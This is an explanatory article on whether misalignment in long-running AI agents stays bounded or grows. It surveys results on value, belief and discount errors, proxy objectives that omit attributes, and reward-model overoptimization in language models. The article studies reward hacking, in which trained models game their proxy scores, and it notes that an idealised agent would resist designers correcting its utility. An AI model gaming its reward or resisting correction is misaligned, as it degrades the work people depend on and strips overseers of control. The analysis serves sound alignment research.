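# Do errors in an AI agent's values, world model or discounting stay bounded or grow over time?

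## What does it mean for misalignment to stay bounded or to grow?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and observes what happens. Alignment is the degree to which the agent does what its designers or users intend, and misalignment is the shortfall. An agent may be misaligned because it pursues slightly the wrong goal, works from a slightly wrong picture of the world, gives too little weight to the future, or chooses its actions imperfectly. Designers can't expect to remove all of these errors, so for an agent that runs for a long time, it matters whether the effect of a small error stays about the same or builds up over time.

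Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, answered this for one mathematical model, in which agents can rewrite the rules by which they act. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) built the model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and used it to prove that the freedom to self-modify does no harm to an agent that chooses perfectly, foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its present goals. Tětek and colleagues asked how that result changes when the agent is only nearly perfect.

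### One agent, step by step

Consider a program that heats an office building. Every hour it takes an action by setting a valve, then receives an observation made up of readings from the thermometers and the gas meter. Its history is everything it has done and observed so far, and its policy is the rule that picks the next action from that history. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes much the same loop as the basis of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making decisions in sequence. Textbooks often simplify the loop by assuming that the latest observation reveals the whole state of the environment, so the agent can forget the rest of its history. The model of Everitt and colleagues doesn't make that assumption, so what the program does tonight may depend on a reading from last winter.

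Three more things determine how the program chooses. Its utility function scores each hour from 0 (frozen pipes) to 1 (comfortable rooms and a low gas bill). Its world model, or belief, gives the probability of every possible set of readings after every possible action. For each hour of delay, the program multiplies utility by its discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an hour of comfort at this time tomorrow counts about 0.79 times as much as an hour of comfort now (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79).

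In symbols, let hₜ be the history with which the agent enters step t. The policy π turns hₜ into an action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The utility function u gives hₜ a score u(hₜ) between 0 and 1, and the belief ρ assigns to hₜ and aₜ a probability distribution over the next observation. The value of a policy from step t on is its expected discounted sum of utility:

V(π, hₜ) = E[ u(hₜ) + γ·u(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·u(hₜ₊₂) + … ]

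Here E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Discounting restarts at every step, so the score of step t has weight 1 whether t is 5 or 5 million.

Since no single score exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 that ceiling is 100. The same expression gives the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. In *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025), the horizon scales like 1/(1−γ), and a constant reward r per step is worth r/(1−γ) in total. This horizon is only a rough measure, because with γ = 0.99 the next 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines the horizon more exactly, as the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen fraction of the weight. By that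 definition, an agent with γ = 0.99 needs 459 steps to include 99% of it.

These numbers make a convenient running example: γ = 0.99, an attainable value of 100, and an error of 0.01.

### Four small errors

Tětek and colleagues study four imperfect agents. The first three choose perfectly given what they mistakenly want or believe. An asterisk marks the correct version of each quantity.

An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function u that differs from the intended u* by at most ε on every history. If the designers would score an hour at 0.80 and ε is 0.01, the heating program scores it between 0.79 and 0.81.

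An agent is ε-ignorant if, after every history and action, its belief ρ is within ε of the correct ρ* in total variation distance. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, where an event is any set of possible observations. Suppose that after some valve setting the rooms turn out warm, mild or cold with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, while the program's figures are 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. The distance is 0.01, because the two probabilities of any event differ by at most that much.

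This limit applies to the absolute difference between probabilities, so it allows large relative errors about rare events. If the program gives a burst boiler a chance of one in a million when the true chance is one in a hundred, its error is still just under 0.01. Tětek and colleagues also define a stricter limit on relative error, which requires the ratio of believed to correct probability to lie between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε for each observation. The boiler estimate falls far outside this limit because it is off by a factor of ten thousand.

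An impatient agent has a discount factor γ below the intended γ*. Even a small drop, from 0.99 to 0.98, halves the effective horizon from 100 steps to 50. The paper does not cover excessive patience, on the grounds that long-run optimization is hard, so an agent is more likely to look too few steps ahead than too many.

An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choice in a given history costs at most ε of value compared with the best choice. Let Q(h, a) be the value of taking action a in history h, counting everything that follows from it. Then the condition is

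Q(h, π(h)) ≥ (the largest attainable Q in h) − ε

"Everything that follows" includes self-modification, because every action in this model consists of a move in the world and a choice of the policy that will pick the next action. The condition applies to one history at a time, so an agent can satisfy it at step 1 and violate it at step 1,000.

ε has different units in different cases. For utilities and beliefs, it is an error per step, which can recur at every step for as long as the agent runs. For the ε-optimizer, it is an amount of total value. In the running example, a score that is wrong by 0.01 every hour can shift the value of a course of action by 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is 1% of what is attainable. An ε-optimizer with the same ε can give up at most 0.01 out of 100, equivalent to losing 0.0001 at every step, so it starts with a much tighter guarantee.

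Tětek and colleagues proved that an error of fixed size in the utility function, the belief or the discount factor causes the same worst-case loss of value at every step t. They also proved that if an agent chooses imperfectly and can modify itself, the loss may grow exponentially with t until it equals all the value the agent could have attained.

### Three measures of loss

Whether a loss counts as growing depends on how we measure it. The result above concerns value loss at time t. After the agent has run up to step t, modifying itself along the way, this loss is the difference between the value still attainable from the history it has reached and the value it will actually attain. Misalignment is bounded if this loss stays below a limit that does not depend on t, and growing if it increases with t.

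Utility has a cap, so every agent's value loss is bounded in a trivial sense. In the running example, it cannot exceed 100. The useful distinction is between a loss that stays small at every t if the initial error is small and a loss that can climb towards 100 however small the initial error was.

Tětek and colleagues deliberately do not scale the loss down for the steps already past. If they did, everything from step 1,001 onwards would count for at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ × 100, or about 0.004, so even total ruin at step 1,001 would barely change the loss. They concede that anyone who cares only about discounted value as seen from the start has no reason to worry about such a ruin. Their measure suits people who will have to live with the agent at step 1,001, and designers who care about the long run but added a discount factor only because planning that far ahead was computationally infeasible.

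A second measure divides the value loss by the attainable value, so that losses can be compared across discount factors. For example, a loss of 5 is 5% of the maximum when γ = 0.99 but 50% when γ = 0.9. Leike and colleagues make a similar correction in their definition of value, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1.

The third measure, called regret, weights every step equally instead of discounting later ones. It is the total expected reward that an agent has forgone since the start, compared with the best policy for that period. The table follows an agent that earns 0.99 at every step when it could earn 1.

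| Step | Value loss at that step | Share of attainable value | Undiscounted running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 100 |

This agent's misalignment is constant by the first two measures. It rises without limit by the third, although the available utility rises too and the agent has always lost 1% of it. Regret figures from different works are also hard to compare because definitions of regret vary. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) defines regret as the sum of the value losses at successive steps. The agent in the table has a regret of 10,000 after 10,000 steps under that definition, because each step's shortfall counts toward the value losses of many earlier steps.

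The measures can also differ in the opposite direction. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with two arms, one always paying 1 and the other 0, and an agent that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps the agent has missed out on only 20 units of reward, but its value loss is still at least 1 at every bad step, however late.

A more serious gap is that value loss at time t takes the agent's current state as given, however bad, and measures only how well the agent does from there. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) calls this quantity "residual regret" and shows that it is one of three parts of the total shortfall. The other two are the losses already incurred and the loss from having reached a worse state than the best policy would have reached. The paper focuses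 on residual regret because it is the only part the agent can still control.

Their own example shows how large the other parts can be. An agent makes one wrong choice at the start and is stuck permanently in a state where the best action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, when the other choice would have led to 1 per step. It recognises its mistake at once and acts perfectly from then on. Its value loss is 0 from step 2 onwards, but its total shortfall against the other choice grows by 0.5 at every step, without limit. Leike and colleagues make the same point about traps, where all actions are equally bad and therefore all count as optimal.

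The decline can also be gradual. Suppose the heating program wears out the boiler, which lowers the best hourly score it can still reach by 0.0001 every hour, and suppose the program could stop the wear at any time without lowering its score. Its value loss at each hour is 0.0001 × (0.99 + 2 × 0.99² + 3 × 0.99³ + …), which is about 1, the same as in the table. But the attainable value drops from 100 to 50 after 5,000 hours, and to 10 after 9,000 hours. The value loss is still about 1, but it has grown from 1% of the attainable value to 10%. A constant value loss therefore limits how far the agent falls short of the best it can still do, but not how much that best has already declined.

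### What the model assumes

Tětek and colleagues set out their assumptions at length. Six of them bear most on whether the result carries over to other agents.

- The error is uniform. It never exceeds ε in any possible history, including histories unlike anything the agent met in training. The paper allows that a spread of errors, with large ones rarer than small ones, might be more realistic.
- Utility lies between 0 and 1 at every step. One can rescale any fixed range to fit, but making room for a catastrophe squeezes ordinary differences together. If a burst boiler is a thousand times worse than a chilly afternoon, then on the 0-to-1 scale the chilly afternoon costs 0.001, and an error of 0.01 swamps it.
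- Discounting is exponential, so each step of delay multiplies utility by the same factor. This is the standard choice in the field, and the only rule that stays the same over time and leaves an agent's preferences consistent. In slides of the same title as the paper, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) nevertheless call it "the culprit". Leike and colleagues give an example of a different discount function, under which the horizon lengthens as the agent gets older.
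- Self-modification is unlimited. At any step the agent can install any policy for which the model has a name, and doing so has no side effects on utility or observations. Everitt and colleagues overestimate this ability on purpose, since less capable agents have fewer opportunities to modify themselves. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a learning agent follows a single policy whose output depends on its history. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, on the other hand, has modified itself.
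- No human corrects the agent. The model contains no corrigibility, the property of letting people correct one's goals or behaviour without resisting. Everitt and colleagues note that even their well-behaved agent would resist if its designers had specified the wrong utility function and wanted to change it.
- The analysis is worst-case. It gives the most that an agent of a certain accuracy can lose, in an environment that happens to punish its particular error. On this the slides are blunter than the paper. According to the slides, agents that optimize imperfectly "deteriorate exponentially in time". In the paper, Tětek and colleagues write that their results "do not imply that every such agent will actually perform this poorly".

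## How much does an error in values cost, and does the cost grow?

Suppose the heating program chooses perfectly but scores some hours 0.01 too high and others 0.01 too low. It compares whole courses of action, so these small errors can add up over many hours and change its choice. Tětek and colleagues work out how large the total error can get and why it doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running.

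### The limit on a uniform error

The proof has two steps. Take any policy π and any history hₜ, and calculate the value of π twice, once with the agent's utility function u and once with the intended one, u*. Both calculations cover the same futures with the same probabilities. Only the scores differ, by at most ε at each step, so the two values differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

This is Lemma 16 in the paper. In the running example the limit is 1.

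The next step, Lemma 8, compares two policies. Let π be the best policy by the agent's utility function and π* the best by the intended one. Write V for values calculated with u, V* for values calculated with u*, and D for ε/(1−γ). Then

V*(π*) − D ≤ V(π*) ≤ V(π) ≤ V*(π) + D

The first and last inequalities come from Lemma 16. The middle one holds because the agent chooses perfectly by its own utility function, so it can't rate π* above π. V*(π) is therefore at least V*(π*) − 2D, and the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) (Theorem 9). The factor of 2 appears because the agent may underrate the best policy and overrate a worse one at the same time. For example, the heating program may rate a policy worth 100 and a policy worth 98 both at 99, so it can choose the worse one and lose 2 out of 100.

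The limit on the loss is 2 at step 1 and still 2 at step 5 million, because the error stays within ε in every history and discounting restarts at every step. Self-modification doesn't change this. An agent that chooses perfectly installs a new policy only if it is at least as good by u, so the policy it runs at step 1,000 is still a best policy by u. The share of value at risk doesn't depend on the discount factor either, because dividing the limit by the ceiling of 1/(1−γ) leaves 2ε, or 2% in the example.

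An agent can lose this much. Suppose the intended score is 1 after a good action and 0.98 after a bad one. An agent that scores both at 0.99 is off by only 0.01 each time, but it sees no difference between them and may take the bad action forever. It then loses 0.02 at every step, for a discounted total of 2. The agent can lose almost as much without a tie. If the intended score after the bad action is 0.981, the agent may score it at 0.991, strictly prefer it, and lose 0.019 per step.

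Theorem 10 shows that the losses from random errors don't cancel out. If a coin flip makes each score in the same two-action world 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low, with a cap of 1, the good action gets 1 or 0.99 and the bad one gets 0.99 or 0.97. In one case out of four, both get 0.99, and the agent may choose wrongly and lose 0.02. If it does, the loss averages 0.005 per step, or 0.5 out of 100 in total. In general, the expected loss is ε/(2(1−γ)), a quarter of the worst case. The errors themselves average out over many steps, but the agent picks the option with the highest score, and overrated options are more likely to have it.

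Errors in values do harm only when they favour one option over another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a harmless error in which the score is too high by the same constant everywhere. The score still ranks all options correctly, so an agent that maximizes it makes no mistakes.

The state of the world can still deteriorate within this limit. A uniform error of 0.01 is enough to make the program wear out its boiler, as in the earlier example. If the program scores hours of hard running 0.01 too high and all other hours 0.01 too low, hard running gets an undeserved advantage of about 0.02. The wear from one such hour reduces later value by only about 0.01 after discounting, so the program runs the boiler hard every hour. The attainable value falls, although the value loss stays well within the limit.

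### An objective that leaves something out

A uniform error means that the designers thought of everything that matters but got each score slightly wrong. They can more easily leave something out, either because they forget it or because nobody can measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the effects of such omissions.

In the model, a state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent has a proxy utility, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want but counts only some of the attributes. The agent changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as it can go.

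Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

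Suppose no attribute can fall below 0. An even split of 5 each uses the whole budget (4 × 5² = 100) and gives the maximum utility, 20. An agent that fully optimizes the proxy raises revenue and quality to √50 ≈ 7.07 each and drops diversity and well-being to 0, which gives a utility of about 14.1. If the agent starts from the even split, utility falls from its first move.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead start their system with high diversity and well-being, and from there the early moves help. The table shows a path that starts this way and always uses the full budget.

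| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises only until the even split and then falls. It falls fastest at the end, where the agent loses almost 1.9 of true utility to gain 0.14 on the proxy.

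By Theorem 1, if the state of the world converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it further, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this alone need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

Under Theorem 2, fully optimizing a proxy drives utility to or below any chosen level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute and rises with those it counts, provided that moving the world far enough in any direction eventually makes its state either impossible or worse than the chosen level. This condition is typically met because of diminishing returns. The proof considers the state with the highest proxy score among all states that are still good enough.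 From there, the agent can always score higher by reducing the omitted attribute further, so it ends up in a state that is no longer good enough.

How bad the final outcome can be therefore depends on how low the attributes can fall. Suppose the attributes in the example can fall below 0, and each unit below 0 frees one unit of the budget of 100. Full optimization then ends at a utility of about −4.5 if the floor is −10, and at −80 if the floor is −50. In the second case, the two attributes in the proxy reach only 10 each.

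### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people update the proxy while the agent works. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and then gives the agent a new proxy, lets it continue, or switches it off. The new proxy should count the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where an extra unit of resources adds the most utility. In the first row of the table, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original proxy is right at that point. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the person should switch the agent off and keep the 20.

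The guarantee of steady improvement has demanding conditions:

- The agent must not waste resources. It may lower an omitted attribute only to pay for one in the proxy. Without this condition an agent could wreck diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the safest policy would be to switch it off at once.
- The agent must change the world slowly compared with the interval between updates, because each proxy is reliable only near the state for which the person chose it.
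- The person must see the whole state and know the sensitivity of every attribute. This is hard to square with the reason for the omission, which was that nobody could measure well-being. It also presupposes that people can pass on their values without error.
- The agent must not hinder the update, so it needs at least some corrigibility.

Another remedy is to forbid the agent to change the omitted attributes. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, if the proxy values its own attributes correctly. But this restriction may rule out any gain. In the first row of the table, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, so a system that can't change them can't improve on 16.

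Combining the two remedies works better. At each update the person lets the agent trade off the most and the least sensitive attributes and freezes all the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state when returns diminish smoothly. In the example it takes two rounds. Trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5, and trading quality against well-being brings those two to 5 as well, for a total of 20. In practice the combination has the requirements of both remedies, including an agent that can recognise and preserve attributes that its designers never described to it.

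### Why one loss is small and the other isn't

Theorem 9 and the recommender example are consistent, because the omitted attributes break the theorem's assumption of a small uniform error. We can compare them by dividing utility by 20, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Near the start of the table, diversity and well-being add up to about 14 in every state. If the designers add a constant 14 to the proxy and test it on states like these, they will measure an error close to 0. By the end, diversity and well-being have dropped to 0, and the same proxy is too high by 14/20 = 0.7.

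A better choice of constant spreads the error more evenly, but no constant gets it below 0.35 in every possible state. With ε = 0.35, Theorem 9 bounds the loss at about 70% of the attainable value. The actual loss is 29%, so the bound holds but is too loose to be reassuring. If attributes have no lower bound, neither ε nor the loss has an upper bound.

In this comparison, misalignment grows while the agent moves the world away from the states where the proxy was accurate. It stops growing when the attributes the proxy omits reach their minimum values.

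*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the same effect in a text generator with three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that raises its proxy score. The proxy scores for the three outputs are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy looks informative in ordinary use because it ranks the two common outputs correctly, but it ranks the worst output first.

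How much this matters depends on how hard one optimizes. Best-of-n sampling, a simple way to optimize, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Average acceptability is 0.74 for a single draw. It rises to 0.84 for the best of five, because the proxy usually picks the better of the common outputs, but falls to 0.47 for the best of 100, because the rare output has almost certainly been drawn by then.

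*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states a more general version of this trade-off. It proves, for its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. It also proves that, for any given length, some proxy of that length does better than the status quo if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

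### Language models trained on learned rewards

Developers test this whenever they train a language model with a reward model, a second model that has learned from comparisons between answers to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy utility. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, suggests that training a model to maximize this score will eventually go wrong. In these tests, the error grows with the amount of optimization, so a model whose training has stopped doesn't get worse for this reason, however long it is used.

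Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and it also scored the results of optimizing against the proxies. As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

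They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gain in gold score fitted two simple formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α stands for the initial benefit and β for the later harm. A model loses its entire gain at twice the best distance under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times the best distance under the second. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, and they compare this cause to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Ordinary random noise in the proxy would only make the gold score rise more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that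 the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Whether noise is harmless depends on how often it is very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true utility plus an error. If the error is independent of true utility and its probability falls at least exponentially with its size, true utility can keep rising as developers let the model move further from its starting point. If very large errors are more common than that, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy score but are no more useful than the original model. A uniform error can't have this effect because it never exceeds ε. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which seemed to have few extreme scores, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true utility.

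In experiments from 2026, true performance sometimes falls and sometimes just fails to improve. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Smaller or larger Qwen3 judges supplied the training signal, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. Between its best point and the end of training, the average model lost 130 Elo points with a reasoning judge and 60 with an immediate one, so the best version would beat the final one in about 68% and 59% of comparisons, respectively.

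In one run, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from the model's own judge kept rising. Other runs had no such drop. The six best combinations of model and judge all peaked at step 420 or later, so training ended too early to tell whether they would have declined.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories but did worse as trainers. Even among reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. This would be expected if average error on familiar examples is a poor predictor of error on the unusual answers that training pushes the writer toward. However, the gold standard also misses some flaws. It was trained on Reddit votes, and one of the configurations it rated highly opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

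*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that the proxy reward of a legal reasoning model rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while its true reward stayed around zero throughout. The training neither measurably harmed nor improved the true reward.

The closest match to an omitted attribute comes from rubric training, in which a judge model checks answers against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained model met more of the listed criteria, but its factual precision, relevance and conciseness, which the rubric didn't list, got worse. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one when they judged the answers as a whole. A stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can't reward what the rubric leaves out.

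*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why a judge that is too lenient by a constant amount can't produce such a divergence. The experiment grades every answer with both the judge used for training and a stronger one from another model family. Constant leniency would shift a judge's whole curve, but it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. A bias that grows as the answers change still could, and the stronger judge can also be wrong.

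No single curve fits every imperfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score* also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery among the possible outcomes. What developers can influence is how far they may optimize before the benefit runs out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that scales with

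√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization can't raise the limit, and performance may level off or fall. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, by selecting among up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and the best gains followed the square root of log M closely. More data therefore helps, but slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

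Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and build a new reward model, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If training covers the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with one round. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round. The extra rounds offset only the harm measured by β, not the loss from ordinary noise in the reward.

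## How much does an inaccurate world model cost, and when do its errors compound?

An agent with exactly the right values can still choose badly because it mispredicts the results of its actions. An error in one hour's score affects only that hour, but an error in a prediction carries over into every later prediction in the same plan. If the heating program wrongly predicts a mild evening, its predictions about the pipes at midnight and the gas bill in the morning will also be wrong. An error in beliefs can therefore cause a far larger loss than an equally large error in values, although each kind of error has a worst-case loss that stays the same at every step t.

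### How errors build up within a plan

Suppose the program is ε-ignorant, meaning its belief is always within ε of the correct one in total variation distance. Tětek and colleagues use a coupling argument to work out how far apart the believed and actual futures can be after t steps. Coupling means driving two random processes with the same random numbers so that they agree as often as possible.

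At the earlier valve setting, the probabilities of warm, mild and cold rooms are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but the program estimates them as 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. We can draw one whole number at random from 1 to 100 and use it to set the outcome in both the actual building and the program's modeled one. From 1 to 69 both are warm, from 70 to 89 both are mild, and from 90 to 99 both are cold. At 100 the actual building is warm and the modeled one is cold. The two therefore match with probability 0.99.

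While the buildings match, they have the same history, so the same argument applies to the next hour. The probability that they match for t hours in a row is at least (1−ε)ᵗ. Once they differ, the proof allows them to have nothing in common. It follows that the believed and the correct probability of any event in the next t steps differ by at most

1 − (1−ε)ᵗ

For ε = 0.01, this limit is 1% after one step, 10% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. It grows almost in proportion to t at first, then levels off because the error can't exceed 100%.

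### The limit on the loss

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the expected score t steps ahead is also off by at most 1 − (1−ε)ᵗ. Adding up these errors with discounting gives the largest possible error in the value of any one policy (Lemma 17):

γ(1 − (1−ε)) + γ²(1 − (1−ε)²) + … = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

The current step contributes nothing, because the agent already knows its score. (The published proof treats that score as uncertain and then drops a factor of 1/γ, but the final formula is right for value as defined here.)

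As with values, the possible loss is twice this error. According to Theorem 11, an ε-ignorant agent that otherwise chooses perfectly loses at most

2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε))

In the running example this is 2 × (100 − 50.25), or about 99.5 out of 100. A belief error of 0.01 therefore leaves almost no guarantee, whereas a value error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 2. The belief error has to shrink to 0.0001 to bring its limit down to about 2.

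That factor of 100 is the effective horizon, the number of steps over which a small error in beliefs can build up. Such an error can lose the agent a fraction of the attainable value equal to about 2ε times the horizon, compared with 2ε for an error in values.

Tětek and colleagues also give an example of how much an agent can lose. In terms of the heating program, suppose each hour scores 1 until the boiler bursts and 0 from then on. One valve setting is safe, and another has a 2% chance per hour of bursting the boiler. The program's model assigns both a risk of 1%, so it is off by 0.01 in each case. The program therefore rates the settings equally and may choose the risky one every hour. That choice has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 33.6, so the program loses about two thirds of the attainable 100.

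The table shows how these figures change with the horizon for an error of 0.01, as shares of attainable value.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Limit for a value error | Limit for a belief error | Loss in the boiler example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2% | 17% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2% | 99.5% | 66% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2% | 100% (no guarantee) | 95% |

The errors compound over the planning horizon but not over calendar time. In the formula, t counts steps ahead of the present. When the program enters hour 5 million, its history consists of real readings, so the building it imagines again starts out identical to the actual one. The worst-case loss from that point is 99.5, the same as in the first hour. As with errors in values, self-modification does not increase this loss.

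However, the value loss again leaves out damage already done. With the risky setting, the boiler lasts 50 hours on average. Once it bursts, the value loss drops from about 66 to 0 because no more value is attainable.

Random errors do less damage, but still much more than random errors in values. Theorem 12 considers a similar world in which the risky setting has a 1% chance of causing permanent failure and each believed probability is randomly too high or too low by ε. The agent again favours options that it overrates, and it takes the worse action with a probability of at least 1/8 at each step. The expected loss is

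1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/8))

or about 11 out of 100. The corresponding figure for random errors in values was 0.5.

The boiler example works only if the limit on error is absolute, because the program believes the risk is 1% when it is actually 2%. According to Theorem 11, an agent can lose almost as much under the stricter limit on relative error, but the example in the proof breaks that limit, because the agent believes in a risk of about 1% where the true risk is zero. Under a relative limit of 1%, the boiler program would have to estimate the 2% risk at between 1.98% and 2.02%. Such errors accumulate much more slowly. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between probability distributions, the believed and actual distributions over futures would differ by at most about 5% after 100 steps, and the loss would stay below about 9 out of 100.

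### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used a similar result, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It limits the difference between a policy's value in a learned model and its value in the real environment. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that, for scores between 0 and 1, amounts to

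εᵣ/(1−γ) + γε/(1−γ)²

Here εᵣ is the largest error in the score, and ε is again the total variation error in the predictions. Doubling the horizon doubles the first term but roughly quadruples the second. Luo and colleagues say this quadratic growth is why some methods plan fewer than 10 steps ahead in a learned model.

In the running example, the second term comes to 99. Doubling it to allow for the choice between policies gives 198, although the agent can't lose more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the usual proof. That proof adds ε of new error at every step, so with ε = 0.01 the prediction is 100% wrong after 100 steps and 200% wrong after 200. But the part of a prediction that is already wrong can't go wrong again. Only the part that is still right is at risk, and it shrinks by at most a factor of 1−ε per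 step. Their corrected limit is

1/(1−γ) − (1−εᵣ)/(1−γ(1−ε))

When the scores are correct, this is exactly Lemma 17. Both proofs track how much probability the believed and actual futures still share. Tětek and colleagues use coupling, and Lobel and Parr calculate the overlap directly.

Lobel and Parr also show that no tighter upper bound on the value error of a single policy is possible. In their example, the agent in the real environment stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, the agent has probability ε at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives 0. This error has the same effect on the policy's value as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−ε) in the real environment. In the running example, the lower factor is 0.9801, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

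For very small errors, the old and new limits almost agree. With ε = 0.0001, they are 0.99 and 0.98. The gap widens once ε is no longer small compared with 1−γ, so with a longer horizon, the old lemma starts to overstate the damage at a smaller ε.

In both versions, ε is the model's largest error in any situation, which is hard to measure. Luo and colleagues present a variant that uses the model's average error on its training data instead. This variant needs an extra term for how far the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Both the error term and this extra term grow with the square of the horizon, so a good test score guarantees little if the agent then behaves very differently from the policy that collected the data.

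### Stable and unstable dynamics

Total variation distance measures how often two predictions differ, but not by how much. If the temperature next hour is certain and a model always predicts it 0.01 degrees too high, the distance is 1, the maximum, and Theorem 11 gives no useful limit. Whether such an error matters depends on how much it grows or shrinks over later steps.

Suppose a quantity x follows the rule x(t+1) = a·x(t), and a model uses the right rule but adds 0.01 too much at each step. Every step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new 0.01. After t steps the error is

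0.01 × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹)

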